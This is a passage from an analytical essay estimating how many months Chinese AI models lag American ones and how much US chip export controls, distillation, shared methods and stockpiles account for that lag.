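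There is less evidence about general ability in late 2026. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that the model matched an American one within 93 days on one index, but on another was 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private. Epoch AI finds that open-weight models, which anyone can download, have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so this lag is a fair proxy for the gap between China and the United States, though it would miss any closed Chinese model that was better.

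That four-month lag corresponds to eight points on Epoch AI's index. At 14 points a year, eight points would take almost seven months, so the frontier was presumably advancing faster in 2026. A four-month lag may therefore represent as large a difference in ability as a seven-month lag did a year earlier.

A few months can make a large difference on hard tasks. In CAISI's test, GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800. A 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's 460-point lead gives it 14 times the odds. If GPT-5.5 solves a task half the time, V4 Pro should solve it about 7 percent of the time.

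The gap between Chinese and American models varies by task, as Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, shows. According to The Decoder, it was the first Chinese model to lead a web page-building ranking based on people's votes. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert math problems, it scored about 39 percent, while some American models scored close to 90. The Decoder also reports that in a joint British and American test of 41 software flaws, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target system, while the leading American models did so for 20 of the flaws. CAISI cautions that its estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability is less certain than its estimates for other models because it relies on this one benchmark.

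By contrast, The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports a gap of just 2.7 percent between the two countries' best models. This is compatible with a lag of several months, because the size of a gap on one scale is weak evidence of how long a developer would need to close it.

All these comparisons use models that outsiders could test. AISI points out that Mythos 5 is not Anthropic's most capable model. If American companies hold back their best models for longer than Chinese companies do, the real lag is longer than the measured one.

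### From a computing gap to a lag in months

A large difference in computing power can correspond to a fairly short delay, because computing power grows so fast. Suppose American developers have R times as much as Chinese developers, and their amount multiplies by g each year. The Americans had China's present amount t years ago, where gᵗ = R. Taking logarithms gives:

lag = ln(R) ÷ ln(g)

With a tenfold deficit in computing power and fourfold yearly growth, China would be about 1.7 years behind (ln 10 ÷ ln 4, or 2.30 ÷ 1.39). If computing power only tripled each year, the same deficit would mean a longer lag of 2.1 years.

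According to McGuire, the computing used in leading training runs has grown by a factor of 4.2 a year since 2018. Several values of R are reasonable. One is the ratio of the two countries' shares of world computing power, 72 percent and about 10 percent. Another comes from Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), which reports that Anthropic spent over ten times more on computing in 2025 than the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. The last two rows of the table use Epoch AI's estimates for individual training runs, and Epoch AI labels some of these estimates speculative.

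| Comparison | R | Lag in computing power |
|---|---|---|
| United States and China, share of world total | 7.2 | 17 months |
| Anthropic and two Chinese developers | over 10 | over 19 months |
| GPT-5 and Qwen3-Max | 4.4 | 12 months |
| GPT-5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking | 16 | 23 months |

These are all longer than the average observed lag of seven months. At the same growth rate, a seven-month lag would correspond to a deficit of only 2.3 times.

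Much of the difference disappears once the formula allows for better methods. A model's ability depends on how much computing went into it and on how well its developer used that computing. If better methods also make each unit of computing a times as productive every year, and Chinese developers learn them at the same time as American ones, the lag becomes:

lag = ln(R) ÷ ln(g × a)

If a is 3, the sevenfold national deficit gives a lag of about nine months instead of 17, and a tenfold deficit gives eleven. Seventeen months ago, American developers had as little computing power as China has now, but they also had worse methods, so their models were worse than China's are today. The 3 is only an illustration, and the assumption that methods spread instantly is generous to China. Even so, shared methods could plausibly account for more of the difference than any other single cause.

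The national ratio also overstates the gap in computing power used to build models. American companies use much of their computing power to serve customers, and they have far more paying customers than Chinese companies do. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI companies earn about 10 percent as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

Some developers use computing power better than others. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took about 100 times as much computing to train as an Alibaba model released the same month, July 2025. Grok 4 scored only two points higher on the capabilities index, which is less than two months of progress, and the margins of error overlap. GPT-5, released a month later, scored higher than Grok 4 with an estimated 13 percent of Grok 4's training computing.

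### How Chinese developers have narrowed the gap

Chinese developers have had to use computing power carefully, and some do it very well. DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost up to 53 percent less to run than the closest American equivalent on five of the seven benchmarks CAISI used to compare them. That comparison uses the developers' prices, though, and DeepSeek may accept a lower profit than OpenAI.

Chinese and American developers can read much of the same published research. The Chinese companies also publish many of their models, so an improvement at DeepSeek can quickly reach Moonshot or Z.ai. A dozen companies that learn from one another can get more out of a limited supply of chips than if each had to discover everything alone.

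Rented computing power helps more directly, by raising China's share of the world total from about 10 to 14 percent. In the simple formula, this shortens the computing lag by about three months.

#### Distillation

Distillation means training a model on the answers of a stronger one, so that it learns to reproduce results its developer did not have to discover. Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of distilling its Claude models through over 16 million exchanges from 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026). Anthropic competes with these companies and wants stricter rules on them, but it is also best placed to see how customers use its accounts.

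At 2,000 tokens each, 16 million exchanges would contain 32 billion tokens, about a thousandth of what Meituan used to pre-train LongCat 2.0. Distillation on this scale could not replace pre-training. It could help much more in post-training, where a fairly small set of good examples can improve a model a lot.

Distillation also gives a Chinese developer some of the benefit of American chips. Anthropic uses computing power to work out how to get a model to solve a hard problem, and a competitor can then copy the solution for the price of a subscription. But the method works only for abilities that appear in a public model's answers. American companies block many requests to write exploits, which may be one reason Kimi K3 did so much worse on exploits than on web pages.

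It is unclear how much of Chinese models' performance comes from distillation. Thezvi notes in *On Kimi K3* that the model's unofficial score on Epoch AI's index lies exactly on the Chinese trend line, and thinks its practical performance may be about what one would expect from a 2.8-trillion-parameter model. So there is no sign that distillation suddenly became more powerful in 2026. But Chinese developers may have been distilling for years, in which case the trend line already includes the benefit.

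In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, Tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) distinguish what Chinese companies achieve with their own chips, talent and data from what they get from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation and espionage. They think distillation deserves particular attention, partly because American companies could do something about it. If much of China's progress comes from the United States, Chinese developers would slow down when American ones did, and a short lag would not mean that they could soon take the lead.

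#### Stockpiles and delays

The controls began in October 2022 but cut off Chinese developers' foreign supplies only gradually. The H20 stayed legal until April 2025, and renting Nvidia chips abroad was largely unrestricted until November 2026.

A model released in 2026 may therefore depend heavily on chips that its developer could not buy today. Stockpiles are part of the reason the lag is short, but they can't keep it short indefinitely. Under the simple formula, if American computing power grows fourfold a year and China's grows threefold, the lag increases by about two and a half months each year. If China's only doubles, the lag increases by six months a year. McGuire expects the gap to widen in this way because Chinese chip production is growing much more slowly than the computing power that leading models need.

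So far the models show no such trend. If anything, the measured lag was a little shorter in 2026 than the average since 2023.

### What Chinese developers report about shortages

DeepSeek has repeatedly called access to computing power its biggest constraint, according to McGuire, and it did so again in the December 2025 technical paper for its V3.2 model. Developers have some reason to blame their hardware when a model falls short, but DeepSeek also had reasons to keep quiet, because Chinese officials want companies to show confidence in domestic chips. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) described Chinese technology leaders also lowering expectations in January 2026.

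Gradient Flow's *China's AI Strengths Are Real. So Are the Structural Drags Behind Them* argues that chip shortages mainly slow iteration. Before a large training run, developers try out many ideas on small models. A company with plenty of chips can test ten ideas at once, while a company with few has to choose two or three and may pick the wrong ones. Gradient Flow thinks the American lead is largest in coding agents, which write and test software over many steps, and sees no sign of it shrinking.

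There is much less evidence that shortages have delayed particular models. The best-known delay, that of DeepSeek's R2, had as much to do with the quality of Huawei's hardware and software, and with official pressure to use them, as with a lack of chips. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot released at least five leading models between April and October 2026. Companies that regularly had to postpone training for lack of chips would struggle to keep up that pace.

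There is no good public evidence of how much Chinese companies ration AI services. Huawei is clearly rationing chips, since it turns away orders. But a cloud company that can't get enough chips may raise its prices, offer a smaller model or make users wait, and outsiders can't easily distinguish these responses from ordinary business decisions. Shortages could therefore be limiting how much AI China uses without showing up in a comparison of its best models.

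In Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (August 2026), an American observer of open models admits to some denial about how well Chinese developers keep up. American companies have a "commanding resource lead" but have not pulled away. The formula would explain this, because it implies that a constant ratio of resources produces a constant lag. American companies would pull away only if their advantage kept growing.

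### Money, customers and Beijing's own limits

China would probably be behind even without export controls. The Next Web reports that private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a 23-fold difference. American cloud companies spend about seven times as much on AI data centres as their Chinese competitors, and McGuire cites a Goldman Sachs projection that the ratio will rise to nine by 2027. China's AI companies have a tenth of the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, so they could hardly buy as many chips even if every restriction ended.

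McGuire argues that Chinese cloud companies spend little because they can't get the chips to fill a data centre. Recent orders partly support this. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent tried to spend $35 billion on RTX Pro 5500 cards, enough to buy more than a million H200s at the price of roughly $30,000 each implied by a university tender. Even if only a third of the orders were serious, these companies have money for chips that nobody will sell them, though not enough to match American spending.

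The timing also suggests other causes. The Next Web puts the gap between American and Chinese models at 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. The first controls had then been in place for seven months, and Chinese companies could still legally buy the H800. Export controls can explain very little of that early gap, which later narrowed as the controls became stricter.

Since the second half of 2025, Beijing has also caused part of the shortage, most visibly by holding back the H200s reportedly stored in Hong Kong.

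### How much of the lag the controls explain

Roughly estimating the effect of export controls requires guessing how much China would have bought without them. Nvidia earned 20 to 25 percent of its revenue in China before the controls began, according to McGuire. If China had kept 22 percent of the world's AI computing power and the United States had 60 percent, the United States would have 2.7 times as much as China, compared with about 7.2 times in reality.

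Because the lag depends on the logarithm of this ratio, the increase from 2.7 to 7.2 accounts for about half of the lag at any growth rate, or two to four of the observed four to eight months. Without shared methods, distillation and the other offsets, the same increase would have added about eight months to China's lag.

This estimate could easily be wrong in either direction. Even without the controls, China might not have kept a 22 percent share during the boom after 2022, when American companies began raising far more money. In that case, the controls explain less. But the calculation also leaves out the Ascends that Huawei could have kept making at TSMC, which might have raised China's share above 22 percent. The estimate covers only the effect on models released so far.

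A delay of two to four months is disappointing for anyone who hoped export controls would keep China a generation behind. The controls have probably hurt Chinese companies more in other ways. These companies pay inflated prices, run slower chips, can serve fewer customers and have hardly begun to build large data centres abroad. Those effects may matter more to a government that is worried about how widely China can use AI, and not only about its best model.

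### Three million H200s

The controls also limit how much computing power China can import. If Nvidia exported three million H200s to China in 2026, as in McGuire's scenario, China would get more computing power from them than it could make for itself in a year until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

Later estimates support the claim. The H200s would provide the equivalent of three million H100s. McGuire's own high estimate for Huawei is four million Ascend 950s in 2027, equivalent to about two million H100s. Epoch AI expects the equivalent of only about one million H100s in 2028 if Huawei has to rely on Chinese HBM. On that projection, Chinese production would not pass three million before 2029, and perhaps not until 2030.

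McGuire imagines Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance sharing the chips equally, with 750,000 each. When McGuire wrote in December 2025, a data centre with that many H200s would have been almost three times as powerful as the largest in operation. But it would now have only about two thirds of the capacity of Colossus 2, and about nine times that of Huawei's site at Horinger.

Three million H100e of chips would roughly double the computing power that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese companies had at the end of 2025, including rentals. That would shorten the lag of Chinese models by about six months under the simple formula, or three and a half months if methods improve threefold each year. These are rough estimates, but either reduction would remove much of the present gap. The benefit might be larger, because much of China's current computing power comes from H20s, which are poor for training.

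Smaller shipments would have a much smaller effect. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong would shorten the lag by one to two months, and the 30,000 to 50,000 that had reached the mainland by November would shorten it by a few days. The effect of licensing the H200 therefore depends on how many chips both governments let through.

McGuire's scenario is far from what Washington and Beijing have allowed, but it shows that the export controls, or Beijing's own restrictions in their place, still keep China from buying a large amount of computing power.

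### Whether the controls speeded up Chinese self-sufficiency

Critics argue that the controls may slow China for a few years and then leave it with a chip industry that the United States can no longer restrict. The controls gave Huawei a captive market and gave Chinese developers a reason to accept inferior chips. In January 2024, fifteen months after the first rule, the company iFlytek released what was reportedly the first language model trained entirely on Chinese hardware.

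Chinese hardware has improved too. Blablová and Rahman found that the best Western chip was about ten times as fast as the best Chinese one in 2018 and three times as fast in 2025. The memory bandwidth of Chinese chips grew by about 24 percent a year between 2017 and 2025, compared with 13 percent for other chips.

Much of this progress depended on foreign components, though. The 910C, the leading Chinese chip in the 2025 comparison, relied heavily on Taiwanese logic dies and Korean memory. China also began catching up years before October 2022. The Chinese government's 2017 AI plan described hardware as a weak point, and heavy state investment followed.

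The controls also stopped at least one promising Chinese chip. In 2022 the Shanghai company Biren announced the BR100, which was designed to perform 1,024 trillion 16-bit operations per second, slightly more than Nvidia's H100. Biren depended on TSMC to make the chip, but American restrictions ended that arrangement, and the BR100 never went into large-scale production. In 2025, Huawei's 910C was still about a quarter slower than the BR100 was designed to be.

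Banning only finished Nvidia chips might well have helped Chinese chipmakers on balance, by increasing demand for their chips. But Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei could make several times as many chips if it had unlimited HBM, which suggests that the limits on its production have so far outweighed the extra demand.

The Ascend 950 is better evidence for the critics than the 910C was. SMIC makes its logic dies, CXMT supplies some of its memory, and DeepSeek uses it to serve customers. Huawei might have developed a similar chip without export controls, but Chinese companies would have had much less reason to build their services around it. Each company that does so makes the next American restriction less effective.

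This drawback of the controls can be measured only when Chinese factories can supply memory and logic chips in quantity. Under Epoch AI's optimistic assumptions, Huawei would produce roughly 14 to 20 times as much computing power in 2030 as in 2026. The critics will have a much stronger case if Huawei reaches that level with Chinese tools, but if it still needs imported machines and parts, Washington will have kept most of its influence over how fast China can expand.
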